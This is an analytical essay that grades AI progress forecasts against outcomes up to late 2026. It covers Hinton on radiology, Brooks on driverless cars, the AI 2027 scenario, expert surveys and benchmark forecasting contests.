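In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now." He said it was completely obvious that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

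Ten years later there are still plenty of radiologists, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades. AI Forecast Ledger's web page *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks Hinton's prediction as a miss.

Hinton accepts that he was "way early", and in an interview in June 2026 he gave two reasons. The first is that a radiologist's time is a large part of the cost of a scan, so when AI lets radiologists do more in the same time, scans get cheaper and hospitals do more of them. The second is that he didn't know what radiologists do. His idea of the job came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a post where he only interpreted scans. Hinton says AI is now taking over the interpretation of scans, and that around a hundred systems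 for it have federal approval in the United States.

Hinton was right about the direction of progress in reading scans, but he expected it too soon. His advice about training radiologists was bad, and a hospital that followed it in 2016 would now be short of staff. He was probably as well placed as anyone to judge what neural networks would learn to do with images, but that expertise didn't help him predict hospital economics or the rest of a radiologist's work.

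### Driverless cars and Brooks's scorecard

In August 2016, Ford announced that it intended to have a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation in 2021". A level 4 car needs no human to take over, though it may be limited to certain areas and weather. No such vehicle had gone into service when Ford stopped investing in Argo AI, the company developing the system, in 2022.

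The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a list of twenty predictions of this kind by senior executives, which he first compiled in 2017. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts eighteen whose dates have passed, some by seven years, and says none has come true. More recent promises have also failed. In October 2025 Tesla's chief executive said the company's taxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars by the end of the year. By November the company planned to double a fleet of 30, and each car still carried an employee who could intervene.

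Waymo, Google's sister company, has come closest. By the end of 2025 its taxis were running in five US cities with nobody in the driver's seat. They still depend on remote workers. During a power cut in San Francisco that December, cars at unlit traffic lights sometimes sent them requests to confirm what to do. The requests came faster than the staff could answer them, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions across the city.

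On 1 January 2018, Brooks published about forty dated predictions on driverless cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every year until 2050. Most have the form "no earlier than" a given year, and a few use "by" a given year. Many readers thought him very pessimistic at the time. After eight years, he judged that the predictions had held up well but were, overall, a little too optimistic.

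In his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) settled seven more predictions ahead of their dates, leaving 19 open. One was that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo planned to expand from five cities to ten during 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong. Two others were that robots would not be helping old people wash and get out of bed, or carrying parcels from a van to inside the front door, before 2028. He now thinks both are much further off.

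Readers can easily infer too much from this scorecard, because a prediction that an event will come no earlier than 2028 is wrong only if the event comes sooner. Brooks expects to mark his Mars predictions as "not wrong" in the 2030s even though he now considers them wildly optimistic. His few predictions with a latest date are a better test of whether he was too optimistic. He said that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models did so in 2023. He also expected widely available conversational agents with long-term memory by 2025, and in January 2026 he judged that he had been too optimistic.

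How these predictions are graded also depends on definitions. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service looked and felt like one, but he didn't count it because it used remote staff and Waymo chose where to stop. For the prediction about 50 cities, he relaxed his rule to allow remote help. A grader who applied the relaxed rule throughout might mark his 2032 date as about eight years too pessimistic and the executives as late rather than wrong.

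Even so, a man known for his pessimism was too optimistic about household and delivery robots, which is some evidence that experts don't always expect too little of AI. If they did, his predictions would be a likely place to find early arrivals, and Waymo is the only strong candidate.

### Forecasts graded in 2026: Todd

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts by several groups with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that if a company leader said something would happen in six months, it happened in six to 18 months.

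He also graded his own forecasts. His March 2025 article gave rough figures for what continued progress would mean by the end of 2026, and he judged about three of them on track and "three or four" too slow. He left the count approximate because they weren't formal forecasts. Later in 2025 he answered questions for a forecasting panel and graded those answers more strictly, counting one as right only if the outcome fell within the range he had given. He got three right and two wrong.

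His two misses were both underestimates of benchmark scores. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but AI reached 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI scored 53% a year before that. He did better on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. He expected six hours by the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected three, which AI reached in April.

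His median revenue forecast for the leading companies, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may have been too high. Superforecasters expected $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together, and by July those two had reached $100 billion. He and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

Todd graded his own work before some of the questions had closed, and his two misses aren't independent. Both benchmarks have answers that a computer can check, so one advance in reasoning could have beaten both forecasts. His comparison of the groups draws on more than those two questions, but it gives no overall score for each group, such as a Brier score, so it shows the direction of each group's errors better than their size.

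### Cotra's ten predictions

Cotra made the ten forecasts in *Hurtling through 2026* in January 2026. They cover an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She graded them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), on 13 August, using two AI models, Fable and Sol, for much of the checking.

| Area | Easier task (about 80%) | Status | Harder task (about 20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
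| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player's results at Slay the Spire 2 after 50 hours' play | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
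| Designing games | Make a simple story game as good as the worst ones on sale | Probably done | Make a story game as good as an admired example | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Done "in spirit" |

Cotra used her judgement on the unclear cases. Fable thought an AI had probably organised a birthday party somewhere without anyone writing about it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra leaned towards Sol but left the question open. The maths paper was harder to judge. AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions with computer-checked proofs, but several people told her that AI agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. She counted the prediction as beaten because she had mainly been thinking of the mathematics when she made it.

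Cotra estimates that overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had expected, with maths far ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. Her probabilities imply five successes by the end of the year. By mid-August, 61% of the period had passed. She should have expected 3.8 successes by then if each task had the same chance of being achieved every month, or 2.6 if the chance rose steadily from zero. A generous count gives four, which is between on schedule and moderately early. Most of the support for her estimate therefore comes from how easily AI did the maths, which a plain count of tasks ignores. She was also wary of mechanically raising her probabilities for more extreme milestones because of this estimate.

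### *AI 2027* and its changing grade

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year. Todd points out that the scenario shows the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. They should therefore have expected actual progress to be somewhat slower.

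AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, from early 2026, covers 15 numerical predictions and a larger number of descriptive ones. For each numerical prediction it calculates a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the AI 2027 scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. At that pace, an event that the scenario puts in December 2027, 32 months after the scenario's publication, would take 49 months and arrive in May 2029.

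The result depended a good deal on how the authors averaged the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The authors chose to average within each category first, so that computing power wouldn't dominate, because their main uncertainty is what AI can do with a given amount of it. That is reasonable, but another reasonable method would have shown a mild slowdown instead of a clear one.

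Progress in the time horizon for coding tasks was 1.04 times the pace their model implied, but 0.66 times the pace on their published graph, which contained an error. AI's speed-up of software research was behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. They judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace, though some were easy and one was already true when they wrote it.

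Some individual predictions were too high and others too low. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs for AI to fix, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, while its market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

The authors moved their timelines later during 2025. AI coding ability then improved faster than they expected, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, moved his median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the AI Futures Project graded the scenario again and estimated that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

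By November they were worried about the opposite error. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Although METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to three times the historical rate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all moved their forecasts for AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows progress.

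A scenario that looked too fast in the winter looked too slow on one important measure by the autumn. Anyone who had lengthened their timeline in proportion to the winter assessment would have had to shorten it again within the year.

### Bold public statements

Each year jessicata, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, collects and grades AI predictions by named people. Of eleven about 2025, eight claimed more than happened, one was right, one was partly right, and one, her own, underestimated AI. She warns that this is a convenience sample, and that people who expect a lot from the next year or so are more likely to make striking predictions about it. The 2026 gradings by Todd and Cotra, by contrast, might suggest that nearly everyone now expects too little of AI.

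AI Forecast Ledger has the same problem because it deliberately tracks the most prominent predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve predictions, and only one had come true. That one said AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The four misses were Hinton's prediction and three about 2025: AI writing 90% of code, AI agents joining the workforce, and AI becoming smarter than any human.

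The verdict on a prediction can depend heavily on who grades it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Jessicata marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is a poor measure of programming work. A commenter replied that Amodei might have meant lines of code, though he too thought the prediction had probably failed, and nobody in the exchange had a count that would settle it.

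### Which way the errors go

The clearest comparison is between forecasts of when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous open questions in mathematics. In 2024 Aidan McLau, an AI researcher, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would do so during 2025. In December of that year AI researchers in a large survey gave a median of about 2054 for a similar achievement. Todd later put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations. McLau was nine months too early and the typical researcher about 28 years too late, so any lesson about forecasters' errors depends on which forecast one reads.

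Accuracy also depends on what is being predicted, and even a single forecaster can err in both directions. Hinton was closer on scans than on staffing, and Todd was too low on maths and perhaps too high on revenue. A study of a forecasting tournament for Open Philanthropy found that forecasters similarly underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated most other indicators. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but he is still waiting for the economic growth and job losses that were supposed to follow.

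The pattern of test scores arriving earlier than predicted and other milestones arriving later has exceptions. *AI 2027* and respondents to a separate forecasting survey both predicted faster progress on SWE-bench than occurred, while revenue from AI products grew faster than most forecasters expected. A better guess is that predicted dates tend to be too late for problems with checkable answers and purely digital products, and too early where success depends on physical work, institutions or customers' habits. SWE-bench doesn't fit that pattern either, though scores near the top of a test may rise slowly because the last questions are the hardest.

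When a forecast was made also matters, as the difference between the 1960s and the 2020s shows. Experts in 2022 expected AI to win an Olympiad gold medal in 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, and it did so in 2025. Cotra's 2020 forecast for human-level AI, which centred on the 2050s, was about twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten. But the outcome isn't known yet, so that judgment compares her forecast with newer ones, which is a much weaker test than the one Simon's prediction failed in 1980.

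HLMI falls somewhere between test results and effects on society, because it concerns what machines could do and at what cost, whether or not anybody employs them. Hinton's first mistake, about the demand for scans, therefore has little bearing on when HLMI will arrive. His second mistake is relevant because he treated one measurable task as the whole job, and HLMI requires every task. Forecasters who work from benchmarks also have to judge when success on measurable tasks means that AI can do a whole job. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what time horizon would mean that AI can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would. A forecaster who gets that judgment wrong can predict every test score correctly and still be years too early or too late.

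## Surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a fairer test of experts' forecasts than a collection of individual predictions, because its organisers wrote down the milestones before anyone knew which would come early. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led it four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The first version had 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel, and the next two kept them all. Anyone checking the forecasts can therefore count the milestones that came late or not at all, as well as those that came early.

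### Who answered, and what they answered

In 2016 Grace surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and 352 responded. In the summer of 2022 she repeated the survey with recent authors at the same conferences and got 738 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the third round, in October 2023, when they added four more publication venues, paid participants $50 each and got 2,778 responses. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17% and then 15%, which is about normal for a large survey of specialists.

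To keep the survey short, the organisers asked each person about only a few milestones (four in 2023). Half the respondents estimated how many years it would be until a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In 2016, their median answers for translating as well as an untrained bilingual person were three, seven and fifteen years, or 2019, 2023 and 2031. The other half estimated the chance that a milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

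Grace and colleagues count a milestone as feasible once a lab with ample money and computers could reach it within a year of deciding to try, even if no lab has done so. This makes some forecasts hard to judge, because a task that no lab has attempted might have been feasible for years.

The respondents know the technology, but few are experienced forecasters. Only 7.6% of those asked in 2023 had given a great deal of thought to when HLMI would arrive. In *FAQ*, Grace (2025) defends the survey's methods at length but says people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

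### The 2016 answers, scored in 2023

In February 2023, six and a half years after the 2016 survey, an analyst at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, scored its forecasts for all 32 milestones. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if it could be achieved within a year, so he treated any milestone that AI had publicly reached by February 2023 as feasible a year earlier, and used the probabilities that respondents had given for 5.5 years after the survey. He estimated that respondents had expected about nine milestones to be met. He judged that AI had met ten, though he thought any number from seven to fifteen was defensible.

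The forecasts in the 2016 survey had a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to everything. If the respondents had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26. Someone who had concluded from AlphaGo that experts are too cautious, and had cut every wait in the survey by a third, would have made the forecasts worse, with a score of 0.29.

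That result is fragile because it depends on disputed verdicts about individual milestones. The analyst first counted the milestone for StarCraft, a fast strategy game, as met because DeepMind's program AlphaStar had beaten 99.8% of human players. He changed his mind because AlphaStar hadn't beaten the very best players and the milestone also requires a program to play from a video of the screen. The change lowered the number of milestones met but didn't affect the Brier score, because his method gave StarCraft a 50% chance, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

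The school essay milestone matters more. It requires a history essay that would get high marks and pass a plagiarism check. The analyst marked it unmet, partly because a teacher had given two essays by OpenAI's ChatGPT (released in November 2022) no more than 9 out of 20. Others thought ChatGPT could write such an essay, and the analyst later agreed that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, released just after his cut-off, met the milestone.

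His method gave the essay a 10% chance. An unmet milestone at 10% scores 0.01 and a met one scores 0.81, so with 32 milestones, changing one verdict from unmet to met adds 0.025 to the average. Counting the essay as met raises the respondents' score to 0.24. It also raises the score for the slower version of the forecasts to 0.29, the same as the faster version's, so expecting AI sooner no longer appears to worsen the score. One more such change would raise the respondents' score to about 0.26, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time.

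The method also made the respondents' forecasts look more cautious than they were. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance at three years and 50% at ten, the analyst scored it as 10%, although a straight line between those points gives about 24% at 5.5 years. A better method would probably have given them a better score, but it still couldn't have measured bias precisely from 32 partly subjective verdicts.

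The assessment also depends on when the forecasts are graded. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which mainly covers a separate 2019 survey, compared the 2016 answers with events up to January 2022. The answers implied that AI would have met about four milestones by then, and it had met two, poker and Atari games, though the later graders didn't accept the Atari result. The difference could easily have been due to chance, but if anything the researchers had expected too much progress. Thirteen months later, after ChatGPT, the same answers looked about right.

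### The 2022 answers look much worse

Alexander graded the 2016 answers in June 2023 and was also impressed. He counted six milestones that had come before the median date and six that were late. His table arguably has seven or eight late ones, if it includes every milestone whose date had passed. The respondents had been 90% sure of only one thing that hadn't happened, a win at the game Angry Birds, which few labs had seriously tried to master.

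Then he compared his verdicts with the 2022 answers. Nine milestones had come earlier than the median forecast, and none had come on time or later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early.

Some of the milestones had been met before the researchers answered. The poker program Pluribus beat leading professionals in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 did not expect AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. By 2021, AI could also sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes and write simple Python programs, but the respondents expected both in 2025. The organisers had kept these questions so that the two surveys would match. Alexander wondered whether respondents had assumed that a question about the future couldn't be about something already done.

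ChatGPT provides a better test because it came out about three months after the survey closed. It met five more milestones, which the respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

The count of nine early and none late is weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, and Alexander graded it in 2023, so any milestone already met had to be early and none could yet be late. He also did not count two milestones as met, reconstructing a scene from video and transcribing speech, though he had when grading the 2016 survey. Including them would raise the early count to eleven, but the late count would still have to be zero.

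The 10% dates are more informative. If the respondents were well calibrated, about one in ten of the milestones, or three of the 32, should ever arrive before its 10% date, but eight already had. Leaving out the three that AI had met before the survey reduces this to five or six, which is still too many. ChatGPT alone accounts for five, though, and those errors aren't independent, because someone who failed to foresee one very capable chatbot would get all five wrong.

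The respondents were also poor at judging which tasks would come first. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI met the milestones was only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The 2016 respondents seem to have done better. When the Rethink Priorities analyst randomly shuffled their dates among the milestones, the Brier score worsened from 0.21 to 0.31.

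### Naming a distance instead of a date

AI researchers are unlikely to have become much worse at forecasting in six years. Alexander suggests that they were never forecasting dates. On this account, someone with no clear view of when a task will be possible picks a wait that sounds right for its difficulty, perhaps three years for an easy task, five to ten for a harder one and fifty for a very hard one. They would pick the same wait whatever year they were asked.

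Suppose a researcher estimates in both 2016 and 2022 that AI will be able to write school essays in six years. Her forecasts are then 2022 and 2028. If AI manages it in 2023, the first forecast is off by one year and the second by five, although she hasn't changed her mind.

Charles Platt observed that people always seem to put transformative AI about thirty years in the future, a pattern called Platt's law. People have long joked that fusion power is also always thirty years away. A forecast of thirty years is near enough to interest people and far enough off that nobody will hold the forecaster to it.

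Alexander tested the idea by comparing the median date for each milestone in the two surveys. If respondents had been naming fixed dates, the dates should have stayed the same unless there was news. If they had been placing each milestone a fixed number of years away, every date should have been six years later in the second survey. The typical date was three years later, halfway between the two.

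The round numbers in the answers are another sign of guesswork. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years, and in 2022, 16 of the 32 were exactly five years. People give round numbers like these when they don't have a better estimate. But many of the tasks forecast to be ten years away in 2016 were forecast to be five years away in 2022, so the respondents had noticed some progress.

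The predicted dates didn't move steadily later, either. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than respondents in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones, even though the 2019 wording was stricter and required a public achievement. By contrast, Grace and colleagues found that the predicted dates for 15 of 18 tasks had moved later between 2016 and their two most recent surveys. These comparisons combine respondents' answers in different ways, which may explain some of the movement.

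If the account is even partly right, it undermines the simple approach of correcting new forecasts for past bias. A person who always says "ten years" will predict a milestone too early when it is thirty years away and too late when it is two years away. Her past errors reflect how far away those milestones were, so they don't show whether her next forecast is too early or too late unless you already know roughly how far away the next milestone is.

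### The verdicts by December 2026

Here are some of the survey's milestones, with their median dates and Alexander's 2023 verdicts, updated where later evidence allows.

| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | Met in 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | Met in 2021 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | Met in 2022 |
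| Write a good school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | Met in 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | Met by 2026 |
| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | Met in 2026, on most readings |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Probably not met |
| Beat the best Go players after a human amount of practice | 2024 or 2025 | 2032 | Probably not met |

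The 2016 respondents were most wrong about mathematics. The Putnam is a competition for undergraduates, with problems that are hard even for the best of them. A milestone counts as "feasible" if a lab could reach it within a year, and a lab whose AI could solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad could surely match the best Putnam entrants in that time. The 2016 median was therefore about 25 years too late, and even 2031, the year by which respondents gave a 10% chance of feasibility, was too late.

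The theorem milestone requires AI to routinely and autonomously prove theorems that top journals would publish, "including generating the theorems to prove". The open questions that AI settled in 2026, including the Navier–Stokes problem, satisfy the first part. Cotra's doubts about whether AI could write up its results don't matter here, because the survey's milestone requires only theorems. But mathematicians had posed those open questions, so a strict grader could consider the milestone unmet until AI also regularly comes up with its own theorems.

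On the usual reading, AI proved publishable theorems forty years before the 2016 survey's median forecast and eleven years before the 2022 survey's. The full range of the 2016 forecasts looks better than the median, because respondents gave a 10% chance of reaching the milestone by 2026, and it arrived near the early end of that range. The 2022 respondents did badly on questions that ChatGPT could answer, but they were much closer on mathematics than the 2016 respondents, who had seemed accurate. Their forecasts were 29 years earlier than the 2016 ones for the theorems and 24 years earlier for the Putnam competition.

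They still had the order of milestones wrong in 2023. Grace and colleagues report that researchers that year expected AI to write a best-selling novel twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but the mathematics came first.

The milestones most likely to remain unmet require either physical manipulation by a robot or fast learning. Folding laundry, assembling any Lego set from its instructions, and beating the best Go players after only as much practice as a human gets were all unmet in 2023. Later evidence on similar tasks, from Brooks's review of household robots and Cotra's test with a new card game, gives little reason to think they have been met since.

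By the middle of 2026, the median dates for 28 of the 2016 survey's 32 milestones had passed. Linear interpolation between the 10%, 50% and 90% dates suggests that roughly 19 milestones should be met by the end of the year. Alexander accepted eleven as met in 2023, and two in mathematics bring the count to thirteen. Several others are strong candidates, including translation, which graders were already arguing about in 2023, and reading a text aloud like a voice actor. If six of the other 19 milestones have been met, the total matches the researchers' forecasts, despite very large errors on two milestones.

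The 2022 survey will be easier to judge after 2027, because half of its median predictions fall in that year. By then, milestones that take longer than predicted will have had a reasonable chance to be counted alongside those that came early.

### The Go question is not about AlphaGo

In 2016, the median respondent expected AI to meet this survey's Go milestone in 2024 or 2025, years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It is easy to mistake this forecast for a failed prediction of AlphaGo's victory.

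The researchers answered the survey between 3 May and 28 June 2016, according to *Forecasting AI Progress*. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol that March, and they knew about the match. The survey's Go milestone is to win with no more practice than a human champion gets. In the question, the organisers described AlphaGo's training and estimated that it had played a hundred million games against itself, about two thousand times as many as Lee had played in his life.

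The survey's Go question is about how efficiently machines learn. Grace and colleagues label it "Beat humans at Go (after same # games)" on their chart. Without the words in brackets, the forecast appears to be that AI would need eight more years to do what it had already done two months before the survey. Any press report that cites the survey's Go date as proof that experts underestimated AlphaGo has misread the question in this way.

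If the question is relevant to timelines, it counts against shortening them. The median date respondents gave in 2016 has passed, and AI still doesn't appear to have met the milestone. By 2022, respondents had moved the date to 2032.

### The thirteen-year shift

The researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of being feasible by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

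Grace and colleagues calculated these years by turning each respondent's three answers into a smooth curve showing how the probability of HLMI grows over time, averaging the curves, and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. The results are often called medians, but they are not the middle of the individual answers. They can differ from what a typical researcher said because a few people with extreme views can pull the average up or down.

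The fall from 2060 to 2047 is too large to be explained by a change in who answered. The organisers added four publication venues in 2023, but the HLMI date from respondents in the original two differed from that of the rest by only about three months. Opinion shifted in only fourteen months, during which ChatGPT was released and AI became front-page news.

Forecasts for the individual tasks that HLMI would have to do moved much less than the forecast for HLMI itself. Of the 32 milestones, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year earlier. With that change and the fourteen months between the surveys, a task that had been ten years away in 2022 was just under eight years away in 2023, about a fifth less. The wait for HLMI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24.

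HLMI forecasts also don't fit Platt's law very well. The expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. The forecast date therefore barely changed between the first two surveys, then moved much earlier in the third. Respondents to the 2023 survey had already seen ChatGPT, which weakens the case for shortening their forecast because ChatGPT came early.

### How much depends on the wording

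In 2023, researchers who were asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability of HLMI put a 50% chance 17 years away on average. Those who were asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years put it 34 years away. The organisers had assigned researchers to the two questions at random, so the difference comes from the wording.

This can't explain the thirteen-year shift, since even 34 years was less than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. But it means the choice between two reasonable questions can double the forecast.

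The effect also appears in forecasts of nearer events. In 2016 the median respondent thought AI would have an even chance of writing a top-forty song within ten years. When the organisers asked other respondents how likely AI was to write one within ten years, the median answer was 27.5%.

The other difference in wording had a far larger effect. The organisers asked some people about HLMI, whose definition covers every task, and others about full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is made up of tasks, so achieving HLMI should also achieve full automation of labour, or very nearly. Yet the date for a 50% chance of full automation was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, and the 2023 date was 69 years later than that survey's date for HLMI.

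Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so the gap between the answers doesn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it. They note that before answering about all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further away. Also, only people who got the HLMI question were asked to assume that nothing would badly disrupt science.

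The earlier date may be the less reliable of the two, because someone asked about "every task" may forget the hardest ones if they don't picture any in particular. Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that people have reported the HLMI result far more widely than the occupation result. He proposed combining the two, and his method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

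His analysis also shows that the researchers disagreed widely about dates. A quarter of them put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. He advises against summarizing the results with a single year.

These gaps complicate the argument that experts' timelines are too long. Forecasts for two descriptions of nearly the same thing differed by 69 years, much more than a correction of five or ten years. Anyone making such a correction first has to decide which forecast to treat as the experts' view.

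In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers about their own areas instead of general AI. Researchers said how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance it had covered in that time. If an area had covered a quarter of the distance in five years, constant progress would cover the rest in another fifteen. The median from this calculation was 19 years, a little sooner than the direct HLMI forecast. That is probably too long for these areas, since 60% of the researchers said progress had been faster in the second half of their time there and only 17% said it had been slower. But human-level performance in every researcher's area wouldn't necessarily amount to HLMI, because important tasks might fall outside those areas.

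### Do the milestones say anything about HLMI forecasts?

The accuracy of milestone forecasts is evidence about the accuracy of HLMI forecasts only if the two are related. *Forecasting AI Progress* found no statistically significant correlation in the 2019 survey between how soon researchers expected milestones, such as AI writing novels or folding laundry, and how soon they expected HLMI. Each person forecast only three milestones, so the analysis could have missed a weak relationship. Still, there is no sign that most researchers base their HLMI dates on their expectations for particular tasks, so there is no strong reason to think that errors in one kind of forecast carry over to the other.

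The same study resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and compared the old and new HLMI forecasts of 49 of them. Between the two surveys, AI had beaten leading professionals at poker, either about when the group's 2016 median predicted or slightly earlier, depending on how the answers are combined. Their combined date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, the change could be due to chance, but after seeing three more years of progress in their own field, these researchers, if anything, thought HLMI was further away.

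## Forecasting contests and standing panels

Contest organisers ask for a number, such as the best published score on a benchmark on a given day, and decide beforehand which results will count. This avoids most of the judgement calls that graders of the researcher surveys faced, such as whether a chatbot's history essay deserved high marks. Many organisers also pay for accuracy, which gives entrants a reason to look things up before they answer.

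Contests usually ask for a whole probability distribution. Suppose a forecaster's median for a test score is 40% and her 95th percentile is 60%, so she gives only a 5% chance to anything higher. A real score of 50% would mean that her median was somewhat low, and 70% would mean that she was also very overconfident. If far more than one in twenty results land above her 95th percentile over many questions, she expects too little progress, is overconfident, or both.

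### Steinhardt's contest on four benchmarks

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. He chose four benchmarks and put up $5,000 in prizes for each. Entrants forecast the best score any AI system would reach by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The MMLU benchmark consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. The best score was 44% in 2021. The entrants' central forecast for June 2022 was 57%, but the actual score was 68%. Another benchmark, MATH, uses problems from competitions for strong high-school students. The entrants expected the score to rise from 7% to 13%, and it rose to 50%. They had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, as Cotra recounted on Planned Obsolescence. Their forecast for 2025 was just over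 50%, so the score reached roughly that level three years early.

Results on the other two benchmarks were within the range that the entrants had thought plausible. Scores for recognising actions in short videos rose somewhat faster than expected. Scores on a test of robustness, which uses pictures subtly altered to fool the system, fell somewhat short of the forecast of 70%.

The 50% score on MATH came from a paper that appeared on the day the question closed. If the paper had appeared in July instead, the entrants' MATH forecasts would have looked far more accurate, although AI would have been just as capable. But Steinhardt had other evidence that the surprise was real. He had paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. The June 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast. Steinhardt had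 done no better himself, having thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH too bold.

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own distributions for June 2023. He expected slightly too much progress on MATH, where the result of about 70% was at his 41st percentile, and slightly too little on MMLU, where the result of 86% was at his 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was about as good. Hypermind's entrants did well on MATH, but the MMLU score was again far outside their range. Their MMLU error was at least partly due to carelessness, since their median in July 2022 was 72.5% even though Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods ought to give about 74%.

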